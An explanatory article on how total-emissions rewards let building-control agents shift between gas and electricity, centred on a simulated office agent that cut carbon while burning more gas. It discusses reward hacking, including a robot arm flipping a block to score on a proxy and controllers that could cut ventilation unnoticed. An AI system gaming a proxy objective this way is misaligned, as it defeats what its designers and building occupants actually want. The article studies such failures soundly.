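# Total-emissions objectives and energy-source switching by optimised controllers

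## What does a total-emissions objective measure?

A total-emissions objective measures the combined greenhouse-gas emissions of every energy source a system uses. Engineers give such objectives to the programs that run heating plants, batteries, vehicles and parts of the power grid. *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Avery and Young, 2023), a guide for energy companies, lists ten promising uses of learned control and marks emissions as a possible goal for eight.

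The total is usually measured in kilograms or tonnes of carbon dioxide. It can fall because the system uses less energy, or because it meets the same need with more of one energy source and less of another, which engineers call source switching. One learned controller for an office building cut the building's total carbon emissions while using more natural gas than the old control rules did, an increase that could not be detected from the total alone.

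### One building, two energy sources

Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) describe a typical office heating and cooling plant in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, a public set of building data and simulators. A boiler burns natural gas to heat water. Electric pumps send the hot water to units that warm the air entering each zone, electric fans move that air, and a chiller with an electric compressor cools it. An energy source is a form in which energy reaches the system, so this building has two, gas and electricity. Electricity counts as a single source however it is generated.

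A controller is a program that sets such equipment. Most buildings have several, in layers. In the bottom layer, simple feedback loops open a valve or speed up a fan to hold a temperature at its setpoint. A supervisory layer above them chooses the setpoints. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can be used in either layer (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*). Goldfeder and colleagues put their learning program (the "agent") in the upper layer and had it choose two setpoints, the temperature of the hot water the boiler supplies and the temperature of the air leaving the central air handler.

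They picked those two partly because they shift the balance between gas and electricity. Moving air heats each zone, so a little hot air can deliver the same heat as a lot of lukewarm air. In their simulations, an agent that lowered the water temperature saved gas at once. The zone units then increased the airflow to make up for the lost heat, and some steps later the fans drew much more electricity.

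The simulator advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent reads the building's sensors, chooses its setpoints and receives a number called the reward, which it is trained to maximise over time. The rule that the agent uses to turn sensor readings into settings is its policy. Buildings without a learning agent also have a policy, usually a simple schedule written by technicians. The schedule in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a study on the same simulator, holds the supply water at 350 kelvin (about 77°C) from six in the morning to seven in the evening and at 315 kelvin (about 42°C) otherwise. Researchers use such a schedule as the baseline policy when they evaluate a new controller. Some controllers compute their settings from a physical model of the building instead of learning a policy, and they can minimise the same emissions total.

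### What the addition throws away

The total itself is simple:

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the amount of energy source $i$ the system used, and $f_i$ is its emission factor, the mass of carbon dioxide (or its equivalent in other gases) attributed to one unit of that source. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Carbon Emissions Scoring Tool*, which serves an American rating scheme for homes, applies this formula to a house's annual use of electricity, natural gas, fuel oil and liquefied petroleum gas, multiplying each by its factor and adding the four products. EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, also multiplies consumption of each fuel by a factor, according to the manual on Big Ladder Software's site.

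Burning a unit of natural gas releases nearly the same amount of carbon at any time and place, but the emissions from a unit of electricity depend on which power stations are running. Analysts can calculate electricity emissions using the grid's average emissions rate or the rate for one extra unit of demand.

Some invented numbers show what happens in the addition. Let electricity carry 0.36 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and gas 0.18 kg, and let a building use 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 200 of gas in a day. Its total is 72 kg. A new controller then brings the total down by a tenth, to 64.8 kg. Any of these days would produce that result:

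| | Electricity (kWh) | Gas (kWh) | All energy (kWh) | Total (kg CO₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 100 | 200 | 300 | 72.0 |
| Less of both | 90 | 180 | 270 | 64.8 |
| Less gas only | 100 | 160 | 260 | 64.8 |
| More electricity, much less gas | 120 | 120 | 240 | 64.8 |
| More gas, much less electricity | 60 | 240 | 300 | 64.8 |

On the last of these days, the building burns a fifth more gas and saves no energy, but it gets the same score as on the day when it uses a tenth less of everything.

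With two sources, all the mixes that share a total lie on a straight line, $f_e q_e + f_g q_g = T$, where the subscripts stand for electricity and gas. In the example, using one kilowatt-hour less electricity allows the building to use two more of gas for the same total. With the home-rating tool's four sources, three quantities can vary, within limits, while the fourth adjusts to keep the total constant. The equipment determines which of these mixes a real building can reach, but they all give the same $T$, so the mix can't be recovered from $T$ alone, even though $T$ was computed from the separate quantities.

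The same point holds for changes. If a new controller alters electricity use by $\Delta q_e$ and gas use by $\Delta q_g$, the total changes by

$$\Delta T = f_e\,\Delta q_e + f_g\,\Delta q_g$$

A fall in the total requires only that the sum be negative. It puts no ceiling on either term.

### Rewards that researchers have used

This ambiguity does not arise for controllers that manage a single energy source. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. If the plant runs on electricity alone, as chillers usually do, a higher reward means it used less electricity.

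Carbon enters when the designer multiplies energy by the carbon intensity of the grid, meaning the emissions per unit of electricity at that moment. Jeen, Abate and Cullen (2022), in *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a reward for comfortable temperatures plus this term:

$$r_E[t] = -\phi\, E[t]\, C[t]$$

$E[t]$ is "the total energy consumption in the environment" at time $t$, $C[t]$ is the grid's carbon intensity, and $\phi$ is a constant that sets how much emissions matter relative to comfort. For an all-electric building, this is the sum formula with one source, applied at each time step. Even with one source, total emissions can fall without the building using less energy, because it can move its consumption to cleaner hours. On an example day in one of the simulated buildings, the agent drew the least power in the early morning and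 late evening, when the grid's carbon intensity was highest.

Jeen and colleagues do not say whether "total energy" includes anything besides electricity. This matters because two of their three test buildings have boilers. The buildings come from a simulation library that *Energym* (2021) describes. The mixed-use building in Greece is heated by heat pumps and other electric equipment. The Greek office block has an oil boiler. The Danish seminar centre has heat pumps, with a gas boiler for times when they cannot meet the heating demand.

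The simulator's documentation suggests that the objective counts only emissions from electricity. For the office block, Energym's *Offices* page lists four power readings and none for oil. For the seminar centre, the *SeminarcenterThermostat* page lists the gas boiler's power separately from "total power consumption". The boiler's upper bound is 300 kilowatts and the total's is only 100, so the total is unlikely to include the boiler. The library's developers were clearly aware of the issue in that building, since their own performance score for it counts emissions from both the gas boiler and the grid.

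If $E$ is electricity only, oil and gas burned on site count as zero. If $E$ includes fuel, the formula applies the grid's emissions intensity to heating oil, so the oil's calculated emissions vary with which power stations are running. Either way, the formula is wrong for a building with a boiler. This has little effect on the paper's main result, emissions about 31% below those of a rule-based controller, because that figure comes from the mixed-use building, where everything is electric and the formula is sound. In the other two buildings, the agent's emissions were slightly higher than the rule-based controller's (10.45 tonnes against 9.61 in the office block), and those comparisons are less reliable.

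Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each source its own factor. Their reward is a weighted sum of comfort, cost and carbon:

$$R = u\,C_1 + v\,C_2 + w\,C_3$$

Each of the three terms runs from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and the operator picks the weights. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor* the defaults are 0.2 for comfort and 0.4 each for cost and carbon. The carbon term divides the carbon emitted in a step by the most the equipment could have emitted. Written out, with $W$ for the electrical power of the chiller, fans and pumps, $Q$ for the boiler's gas power, and $r_e$ and $r_g$ for their emission factors, it is

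$$C_3 = -\,\frac{r_e W + r_g Q}{r_e W_{max} + r_g Q_{max}}$$

The numerator is the sum formula. The cost term has the same form, with prices in place of emission factors. The reward thus combines gas and electricity into one carbon figure, then combines that figure with money and comfort. An agent trained on it can accept somewhat more carbon in exchange for a lower bill, and nobody could tell this from the reward alone. Because $r_e$ also appears in the denominator, the carbon term tracks tonnes accurately only while $r_e$ is constant. When the grid is dirty, $r_e$ rises, and a kilogram of carbon lowers the reward slightly less than it would in a clean hour.

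### Why designers add

The total is still a reasonable thing to optimise. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a boiler warms the climate as much as a tonne from a distant power station. If warming is the only concern and the emission factors are accurate, adding emissions from different sources loses no relevant information.

A total is also practical because reinforcement learning generally needs one number per step, as Goldfeder and colleagues note when they introduce their weighted sum. If a designer scored gas and electricity separately, and each of two policies did better on one score, training would need a way to rank them. Emission factors provide one that has a physical meaning. A single figure also makes controllers easier to compare afterwards, as Jeen and colleagues did for six controllers in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Finally, a total leaves the controller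 free to find savings across different pieces of equipment, some of which a separate cap on each energy source would rule out.

A total-emissions objective becomes a problem when the designer wants more than a low total. For example, an owner may have promised to phase out gas, or may assume that "lower emissions" means "less energy". The total is then a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the controller optimises in place of what the designer wants. Lee and colleagues consider the greatest risk of reinforcement learning in the energy sector to be that it "successfully optimises for something that we do not actually want".

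Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on what the designer wants. The standard example is a robot arm described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A side effect, by contrast, is a change that the controller causes and that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If the arm had knocked the blue block off the table along the way, that would have been a side effect, because the reward would have been the same.

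Neither term quite fits extra gas use under a total-emissions objective. The total includes the carbon from the gas, so the objective penalises it, but by less than it rewards the accompanying drop in electricity use. Whether the building's owner is worse off depends on why the owner wanted lower total emissions.

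## What happened when an agent was trained to cut a building's carbon?

Goldfeder and Sipple (2024) trained an agent in a simulated copy of a two-storey office building in California, and it cut carbon while burning more gas. They reported the result in *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training of Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper on the Smart Buildings Control Suite. They trained the agent mainly to show that their simulator could produce a better policy than the building's own. The paper discusses the extra gas in only two sentences of an appendix, so readers have to piece together much of the detail from the rest of the paper and the code.

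### The building and the agent

The building has a floor area of 93,858 square feet (about 8,700 square metres) and some 170 heating and cooling devices. The simulator divides each floor into a grid of cells. At every step, it calculates the heat passing between neighbouring cells, through the outside walls and in from the air vents. It leaves out heat transfer between the two floors and radiant heat, including sunshine.

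Goldfeder and Sipple used three days of sensor readings from July 2023 to tune and test the simulated building. They tried 4,000 combinations of physical constants, such as the density and conductivity of the walls, and kept the one that best reproduced the room temperatures of the first two days. On the third day, which they had held back for the test, the simulated temperatures were off by 0.57°C on average, compared with 1.62°C before tuning.

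That is a decent fit, but only to temperature, and a model like this can match room temperatures while being wrong about how much gas it takes to heat the rooms. Goldfeder and Sipple left the calibration of energy consumption to future work, and so do Goldfeder and colleagues in a later version of the paper. The simulated gas and electricity use therefore has no published check against the building's meters. At least five of the nine tuned constants also ended up at, or almost at, the edge of their allowed range. The authors suspect that another constant, for heat loss to the outside air, came out high to make up for the missing radiant heat.

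The agent controlled the two setpoints already described, for the boiler's hot water and for the air leaving the central air handler. The air setpoint gives the agent another way to shift load between gas and electricity, in addition to trading hot water against airflow. If electric equipment warms the air centrally, the hot water needs to add less heat in each zone.

Goldfeder and Sipple trained the agent with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm in which one neural network picks actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. They first gave it dozens of separate temperature readings, but these were too noisy. It did much better with a histogram counting the readings in each one-degree band between 12 and 30°C. The reward was the weighted sum of comfort, cost and carbon, and the baseline was the policy used in the real building.

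### An 8% better score

Over two days, the baseline policy received a total reward of −12.9 and the best agent received −11.9. The agent's score was about 8% closer to zero, which would mean perfect comfort with no energy used. This agent was the best of several after a search over training settings, and a typical agent would have improved less on the baseline.

Goldfeder and Sipple then looked beneath the score at four physical measures, sorting the readings by outdoor temperature in one-degree bands:

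- Both policies kept rooms very close to their setpoints, and the agent was a little closer throughout.
- Carbon emissions were lower under the agent when it was 14 to 18°C outside and slightly higher in warmer air. The authors judge the overall effect a clear reduction.
- Electricity use was lower in almost every band.
- Natural gas use was higher.

The charts give a percentage change and a significance test for each band, but the text gives no totals for gas or electricity, so it does not show how much gas use rose as electricity use fell. The significance tests also call for some caution, because consecutive readings from one simulated run are very similar, and a test that treats them as independent will make a difference look more certain than it is.

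Oddly, carbon emissions rose in the warmer bands. If electricity use fell there, as it did in nearly all bands, the extra gas must have emitted more carbon, by the reward's own measure, than the saved electricity would have. The agent may have been optimising for something else, most obviously a lower energy bill. Alternatively, because a building stores heat, gas burned in a warm hour may have saved electricity in a cooler one. A chart sorted by outdoor temperature would then put the extra emissions and the savings in different bands.

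Since 2024, Goldfeder and colleagues have expanded the paper's suite from three Californian buildings to eleven across North America. But they report the same two-day returns and have kept the account of the gas increase word for word.

In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) trained two agents on a fortnight in July in the same simulated building. The Soft Actor-Critic agent scored −119.2 and the agent using DDPG, a related algorithm, scored −115.2, compared with −167.5 for the baseline schedule. These are gains of around 30%, though on the same fortnight that the agents had trained on. Both agents also beat the schedule on fortnights starting in August, September, October and November.

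The follow-up's stated aims included measuring energy savings and comfort improvements, but it reports only the combined reward, so it doesn't show whether gas use rose again. Its scores also can't be compared with the earlier ones. The baseline lost about 6.5 points a day in the 2024 paper and about 12 in the follow-up, so the reward, the schedule or the conditions must have differed.

The team averaged the DDPG agent's setpoints over a week and ran the building on those fixed values. Even this crude policy beat the baseline schedule, which they took as evidence that the schedule is inefficient. Some of the 2024 agent's carbon saving may likewise have come from correcting a poor schedule rather than from switching energy sources.

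### What the documentation predicted

The agent in the paper shifted its energy use towards natural gas, the opposite of what the carbon term in its reward was meant to achieve. Google's *Reward Functions*, the documentation for the suite's code, says the agent "will learn to shift energy use to renewable sources" because it is penalised for burning natural gas.

According to the same documentation, the code counts carbon emissions from electricity as well as gas, and the rate for electricity depends on the hour. The error in the prediction is to treat the carbon term as a penalty on gas alone. Using less electricity or less gas improves the term, and which of the two improves it more depends on the emission factors and the equipment.

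The agent also has no renewable source to shift to. Neither of its setpoints controls a solar panel or a wind turbine, and electricity comes from the grid in whatever mix the power stations are producing. The closest it could come is using electricity in cleaner hours, or replacing gas with electricity when the grid is clean enough. The documentation's sentence is wrong as a general description of the reward, though it would be a fair forecast for a building on a very clean grid.

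### Carbon or price?

The authors explain the extra gas in one sentence. Electricity, they write, comes from non-renewable sources and per unit of energy "is significantly more expensive than gas". This seems to be two explanations. The first concerns the carbon term of the reward and the second the cost term. ("Expensive" might mean expensive in carbon, since the authors call both terms cost functions. In that case there is only one explanation.)

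The carbon explanation is incomplete. Gas is non-renewable too, so the origin of the electricity alone doesn't explain the drop in carbon. Electricity must also emit enough more than gas per unit to offset all the additional gas the boiler burns. The price explanation is incomplete because a price difference can lead an agent to prefer gas but cannot by itself lower carbon. If the agent chose gas for its price, the lower carbon was a by-product.

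The reward's formula shows how the two could combine. Let $p_e$ and $p_g$ be the prices of a kilowatt-hour of electricity and gas, and $r_e$ and $r_g$ their emission factors. The reward divides cost by its maximum, $P$, and carbon by its maximum, $G$, then applies the weights $v$ and $w$. Leaving comfort aside, the agent gains by burning $k$ extra kilowatt-hours of gas to save one of electricity whenever

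$$k < \frac{v\,p_e/P + w\,r_e/G}{v\,p_g/P + w\,r_g/G}$$

The right-hand side always lies between the price ratio $p_e/p_g$ and the carbon ratio $r_e/r_g$. If a unit of electricity costs four times as much as a unit of gas and emits twice as much carbon, burning three units of gas to save one of electricity raises emissions but lowers the bill. An agent will make that trade if its objective gives enough weight to the bill. This would produce the slight rise in carbon in the warmer bands.

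How strongly the agent was trained to reduce the bill depends on the reward weights, which the paper does not report. Its example of the suite's reward log has weights of 0.5 for comfort, 0.2 for cost and 0.3 for carbon, which appear to give carbon more importance than cost.

In that example, however, energy cost made up 81% of the penalty, despite having a smaller weight than carbon. The example covers five minutes shortly before midnight in April 2023, when the building was empty and only the hot-water pumps were running. Energy cost was 0.90% of its maximum and carbon was 0.14% of its own. Multiplied by their weights, these give penalties of 0.0018 and 0.0004, which add up to the logged reward of −0.0022. Cost contributed more because each term is divided by its maximum, and the pumps' electricity was a much larger share of the highest possible bill than of the highest possible emissions.

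At those settings, the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity worsened the score more than four times as much as its carbon did. This figure comes from a single step, logged under the baseline policy with the boiler off, and the trained agent may have had different weights. Still, it makes the price explanation hard to dismiss.

The emission factors would help to test the carbon explanation. The code's documentation names a table of 24-hour electricity rates but doesn't print the values, and *NaturalGasEnergyCost*, a page of notes on the code, mentions only "standard conversion factors" for gas. We can calculate one electricity rate from the example log. The pumps drew 1,527 watts for five minutes, or 0.127 kilowatt-hours, and the log records 0.0114 kg of emissions, which is 0.090 kg per kilowatt-hour.

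Whether this figure supports the paper's explanation depends on its unit. Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which contains about 0.05 kg of carbon. If the log records carbon, electricity at that hour emitted about 1.8 times as much per kilowatt-hour as gas, and some switches from electricity to gas would reduce the total. If it records carbon dioxide, electricity emitted only half as much as gas, and a switch would reduce the total only where a little gas replaced a lot of electricity. The paper's carbon charts are captioned in kilograms of carbon, which favours its explanation. However, the rate for one hour around midnight may be a poor guide to the rest of the day.

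Training agents under two further settings would reveal more about the cause of the switch than this kind of inference. In the first, the cost weight would be zero, so the agent would be rewarded only for comfort and low carbon. If gas use still rose, the carbon term would be enough to cause the switch. In the second, the carbon weight would be zero, and a rise in gas use would show that price is enough. Both could be true, because the two terms may each have favoured gas. Each setting would need several agents, since results vary between training runs.

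The runs would not be expensive. The simulator is free, and each of the original agents trained for six days on a single processor. Neither Goldfeder and Sipple nor the later papers report doing them, so the cause of the extra gas is still unresolved.

### A second agent that used less gas

The first version of the paper includes another experiment, omitted from the later version, that complicates this finding. Goldfeder and Sipple trained a neural network on the real building's records to predict how the building would respond to changes in its settings. They then trained agents on this learned model instead of the physics-based simulator. The best of these agents also improved on the baseline, but it tended to burn less gas.

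| | Agent trained in the simulator | Agent trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Slightly better | No significant difference |
| Carbon | Lower at 14–18°C outside, slightly higher in warmer air | Lower in 12 of 19 temperature bands |
| Electricity | Lower in almost all bands | Tended to be lower, except at 21–22°C |
| Natural gas | Higher | Tended to be lower |

The evidence for the second agent is weak. Only two of its 19 temperature bands showed a change in carbon at 90% confidence, and about two would be expected to do so by chance even if the policies were equally good. The drop in gas use reached that confidence level in three bands, and the change in electricity use reached it in none. The analysis also had to exclude weekends, because the learned model kept applying weekday comfort ranges to them.

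The agent held the hot water at around 80°C for much longer each day than the baseline did. That could burn more gas, but Goldfeder and Sipple point out that a higher water temperature need not mean higher energy use, because the fans then have less work to do. The paper doesn't report the water settings of the first agent, the one that did burn more gas. It may have run the water hotter too, which would fit its lower electricity use, but that is a guess.

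If both agents had the same weights, this reward does not always lead to more gas, and the outcome would depend on the model of the building and perhaps on chance in training. But the weights are not reported for either agent, so a difference in weights could also explain the different results.

### When the agent cooled the water

Goldfeder and Sipple also saw the opposite switch, the one described earlier in which cooler water saved gas and the fans later drew more electricity. They warn that this can happen when the weights on cost and carbon are too heavy, and give a combined weight of 0.6 as an example. (They write the threshold as $u+v$, but $u$ is the weight on comfort, so they presumably mean $v+w$.)

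By that standard, the weights in the example log are just inside the safe range, with a combined 0.5 on cost and carbon. The default weights in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* put 0.8 on the two together, which is well outside it.

The reward counts the fans' electricity under both cost and carbon, so it is not a side effect in the sense of something the reward ignores. The paper attributes the problem to the delay between the gas saving and the fans' response.

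A delay matters because agents of this kind discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below one for every step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a penalty an hour away keeps 89% of its weight. With a factor of 0.9 it keeps 28%, and the agent will save a little gas now even if that uses a lot of electricity in an hour's time. Goldfeder and Sipple tuned this factor but do not report the value they chose. They also give no measurements of the fan effect, describing the extra electricity use only as "much higher", so it is unclear whether total carbon rose.

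If carbon emissions did rise, the agent was failing at its own objective, and better training might fix that. The increase in gas use in the main experiment is a different problem, because there the agent improved its score and total carbon emissions fell.

### From one building to a competition

All of these results come from simulations of a single building. The main result covers two undated days, and the outdoor temperatures reported for them are mild. In a cold week, when the boiler works harder, the balance between gas and electricity could shift in either direction. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have no results from training an agent and then deploying it in the real buildings, although they mention "initial live trials" on the project's website.

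A competition now under way will test the same kind of reward much more widely. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) invites teams to write one controller that can run buildings it wasn't developed on. Teams work with six simulated buildings, each with weather from five places. The organisers then score the controllers on six other buildings in five other climates, which makes 30 scenarios of 30 days each.

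Controllers in the competition can adjust far more than the two setpoints of the original experiment. They can turn each air handler and the hot-water system on or off. For each air handler, they set the air temperature, the duct pressure and the share of air to recirculate. For the hot water, they set the temperature and the pump pressure. Each zone also has a damper and a valve to control. A building with two air handlers and 20 zones would have 48 continuous settings and three switches, so a controller would have many more ways to move load between gas and electricity.

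The scoring rule is close to the original reward:

$$r_t = 0.6\,p_t - 0.2\,c_t - 0.2\,e_t$$

Here $p_t$ is comfort, which is zero at best, $c_t$ is the combined cost of electricity and gas, and $e_t$ is carbon. Cost and carbon together have a weight of 0.4, below the level that caused trouble with the fans. The comfort penalty has no upper limit. It grows steadily until a room is five degrees outside the comfortable range and faster after that, so a controller cannot get a good score by letting an occupied building go cold.

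The organisers also made the simulator enforce minimum ventilation, because a controller could otherwise save energy by cutting the building's fresh air, which the score does not measure. A running air handler must keep up a minimum pressure and recirculate at most 70% of the air, and every damper must stay at least 10% open. In the original suite, an air-quality constraint was only optional.

Nothing comparable applies to energy sources. Carbon is still one total, so a controller that burns more gas and uses less electricity can climb the leaderboard without anyone noticing. The leaderboard shows even less detail, since it averages comfort, cost and carbon into one number across all 30 scenarios. The organisers also produce a chart for each run that shows the parts of the reward separately. Someone who knew the prices and emission factors could use a step's cost and carbon to solve for its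 gas and electricity use. Logging the two amounts directly would be simpler, but the rules do not require entrants to report them.

The first round closed on 13 November 2026 and the final deadline is 15 January 2027. No entrant appears to have published separate gas and electricity figures so far. After the contest, the organisers plan to try the winning controllers in real buildings at four partner sites.

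## When does switching energy sources lower the total?

Switching from electricity to gas lowers total emissions when the extra gas emits less carbon than the electricity it replaces. That depends on the emission factor of each source and on how much heat the equipment gets from a unit of each, so the same switch can lower the total in one building and raise it in another.

### The break-even grid factor

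A gas boiler delivers slightly less heat than the energy in the gas it burns, and the ratio between the two is its efficiency. A heat pump uses electricity to draw in heat from the outside air or the ground, so it delivers more heat than the electricity it consumes. Engineers call its ratio the coefficient of performance, or COP. *Distributed Multi-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Network of Energy Hubs* (2023) models the two machines like this:

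$$Q_{hp} = \text{COP}\cdot P, \qquad Q_{gb} = \eta\, F$$

$Q$ is the heat delivered, $P$ the heat pump's electricity, $F$ the boiler's gas and $\eta$ the boiler's efficiency. One kilowatt-hour of heat therefore takes $1/\text{COP}$ of electricity or $1/\eta$ of gas. Multiplying each by its emission factor gives the carbon in a unit of heat, and gas scores better when

$$\frac{f_g}{\eta} < \frac{f_e}{\text{COP}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad f_e > \text{COP}\cdot\frac{f_g}{\eta}$$

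The right-hand side of the last inequality is the break-even grid factor. If gas emits 0.18 kg per kilowatt-hour and the boiler is 90% efficient, the boiler emits 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour of heat. A heat pump with a COP of 3 then breaks even at a grid factor of 0.60 kg per kilowatt-hour, and one with a COP of 2 at 0.40. A resistance heater, which turns each unit of electricity into one unit of heat, breaks even at 0.20.

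The figure of 0.18 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of natural gas agrees with official figures. The US EPA's *GHG Emission Factors Hub 2025* (2025) lists 53.06 kg per million British thermal units, or 0.181 kg per kilowatt-hour, and the UK Government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026) lists 0.18. Both count all the energy in the gas, including the heat that escapes in water vapour, but some boiler ratings leave that heat out. A boiler rated 90% efficient without that heat is only about 81% efficient on the official basis, which raises every break-even factor by about a tenth.

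Electricity varies far more. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) gives average factors for 27 American grid regions in 2023, from 0.110 kg in upstate New York to 0.702 in Puerto Rico. The national average was 0.352, and Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026) puts it at 0.341 for 2024. On the regional averages, a gas boiler beats a heat pump with a COP of 3 in only three places: Puerto Rico, the Hawaiian island of Oahu and eastern Wisconsin. Only Wisconsin has much need of heating. At a COP of 2, gas wins in 14 regions, and it beats resistance heating in 25. (One more unit of demand can cause emissions quite different from these averages.)

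A heat pump can emit less than a boiler even when all its electricity comes from burning gas. According to the UK Government's *Fuel mix disclosure data table, 2024-2025*, gas-fired power stations emit 0.382 kg per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.42 after losses in the wires. At that rate, a heat pump needs a COP of just over 2.1 to emit less than the boiler. On coal power it would need a COP of more than 5, which few heat pumps reach.

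### Thirty units of gas for twenty of electricity

Suppose a controller burns 30 kWh more gas to use 20 kWh less electricity. A 90% efficient boiler turns the extra gas into 27 kWh of heat, so the electricity must have been delivering heat at a COP of 1.35. That is plausible for a heat pump running its resistance backup on a freezing day.

The extra gas emits 5.4 kg of carbon dioxide. If the grid emits 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour, using less electricity avoids 8.0 kg, so total emissions fall by 2.6 kg even though the building uses 10 kWh more energy. If the grid emits 0.20 kg per kilowatt-hour, using less electricity avoids only 4.0 kg, and total emissions rise by 1.4 kg. The switch leaves total emissions unchanged when the grid emits 0.27 kg per kilowatt-hour.

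Official average factors give these results:

| Grid | Factor (kg/kWh) | COP at which a heat pump matches gas | Effect of the swap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Wisconsin | 0.639 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
| United States | 0.352 | 1.7 | −1.6 |
| California | 0.199 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.144 | 0.7 | +2.5 |
| Upstate New York | 0.110 | 0.5 | +3.2 |

If the matching COP is below 1, even a resistance heater emits less than the boiler. The office building where the trained agent increased gas use is in California. At the state's average emission factor for grid electricity, such an agent lowers total emissions only if it adds less than 1.1 kWh of gas use for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it saves.

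### When the bill counts too

The swap can save money even when it raises emissions. If electricity costs 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and gas 5 cents, the swap replaces \$5.00 of electricity with \$1.50 of gas, saving \$3.50. On the grid at 0.20 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it also adds 1.4 kg of emissions. A controller that minimises cost and carbon together will still make the swap unless the carbon price in its objective exceeds \$2.50 per kilogram, or \$2,500 per tonne.

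With $p_e$ and $p_g$ for the prices and $\lambda$ for the value of a kilogram of carbon dioxide, heat from gas now scores better when

$$\frac{p_g + \lambda f_g}{\eta} < \frac{p_e + \lambda f_e}{\text{COP}}$$

For the swap, the break-even grid factor becomes $0.27 - 0.175/\lambda$. This is 0.20 when $\lambda$ is \$2.50 per kilogram and about 0.10 when it is \$1. Below about \$0.65, the break-even factor is negative, so the controller burns the extra gas even if the electricity is carbon-free. Adding a cost term can therefore make the controller use more gas on a grid where the carbon term alone would make it use less.

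This conflict persists in California at current electricity prices. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), from the American energy statistics agency, gives average prices for August 2026 of 14.47 cents per kilowatt-hour for commercial customers nationwide and 29.02 cents for all Californian customers. Its only gas prices are wholesale, at about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at the main trading hub. Buildings also pay for delivery, so the gas price of 5 cents used here remains an assumption.

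At these prices and the national average factor, the swap lowers both cost and emissions, by \$1.39 and 1.6 kg. In California it saves \$4.30 but adds about 1.5 kg, so the objective would need a carbon price of nearly \$3 per kilogram to prevent it. The assumed gas price matters little, because gas would have to cost more than 19 cents per kilowatt-hour before the swap raised a Californian bill.

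Few designers write a carbon price into a reward explicitly, but any weighted sum of cost and carbon implies one. For the office-building reward, with its weights $v$ and $w$, maximum cost $P$ and maximum carbon $G$, the implied price is

$$\lambda = \frac{w\,P}{v\,G}$$

Equal weights therefore don't set a particular value for a tonne of carbon. The one log step published from the office-building study implies a value of at most about \$650 per tonne, if electricity there cost 25 cents.

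Power engineers face the same problem when they schedule generators. *Green Economic Load Dispatch* (2025) describes a common solution, which multiplies emissions by a "price penalty factor" and adds the result to fuel cost. Engineers calculate this factor from the generators' characteristics at a given level of demand. It converts emissions into the same unit as fuel cost, but it isn't an estimate of the damage a tonne of carbon does.

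### Why the mix goes to a limit

One might expect a controller to respond to a small carbon advantage by burning slightly more gas. A linear objective produces something much more abrupt. Let a building need heat $H$ in some hour. If the boiler burns $q_g$ of gas and the heat pump supplies the rest, the total is

$$T = \frac{f_e}{\text{COP}}H + \eta\, q_g\left(\frac{f_g}{\eta} - \frac{f_e}{\text{COP}}\right)$$

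The bracket does not depend on $q_g$. If it is negative, every extra unit of gas lowers the total by the same amount, so the best choice is to burn gas until the boiler reaches its capacity or the building needs no more heat. If it is positive, the best choice is to burn no gas. A blend is optimal only when the bracket is exactly zero, in which case every mix gives the same total.

Grid schedulers rely on the same property. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) models the fossil-fuelled power stations on PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, with a linear cost objective. The exact solution keeps each running unit at or above its required minimum output and loads the cheapest first, filling it before raising the next. A heating plant with a linear objective likewise mixes its sources because the better one has reached its limit and the other supplies the remainder.

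Switching reduces emissions very little near the break-even point. Suppose a building needs 100 kWh of heat and has a heat pump with a COP of 2. At a grid factor of 0.39 kg per kWh, the heat pump emits 19.5 kg and the boiler would emit 20.0 kg, so the optimal gas use is zero. At 0.41 kg per kWh, the heat pump would emit 20.5 kg, so the optimal gas use jumps to 111 kWh. A 5% change in the grid factor therefore replaces all the electricity with gas but saves only 0.5 kg.

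Errors or revisions of that size are ordinary. Bert, Bahou and Robertson (2026), in *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting*, explain why the official British electricity factor fell by 26% in one annual update. Most of the fall came from a cleaner grid, but six or seven percentage points came from changes in the calculation method. A controller that burned 25 kWh of gas to save 30 kWh of fan power would have lowered its reported total under the 2025 factor and raised it under the 2026 one, because the swap breaks even at an electricity factor of 0.15 kg per kWh, which lies between the two.

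Real equipment softens the jump when its performance varies with load. *Distributed Multi-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Network of Energy Hubs* gives the boiler a different efficiency in each quarter of its operating range, so the comparison with the heat pump can come out differently at low and high output. *Green Economic Load Dispatch* uses quadratic curves for fuel cost and emissions:

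$$F_i = a_i + b_i P_i + c_i P_i^2$$

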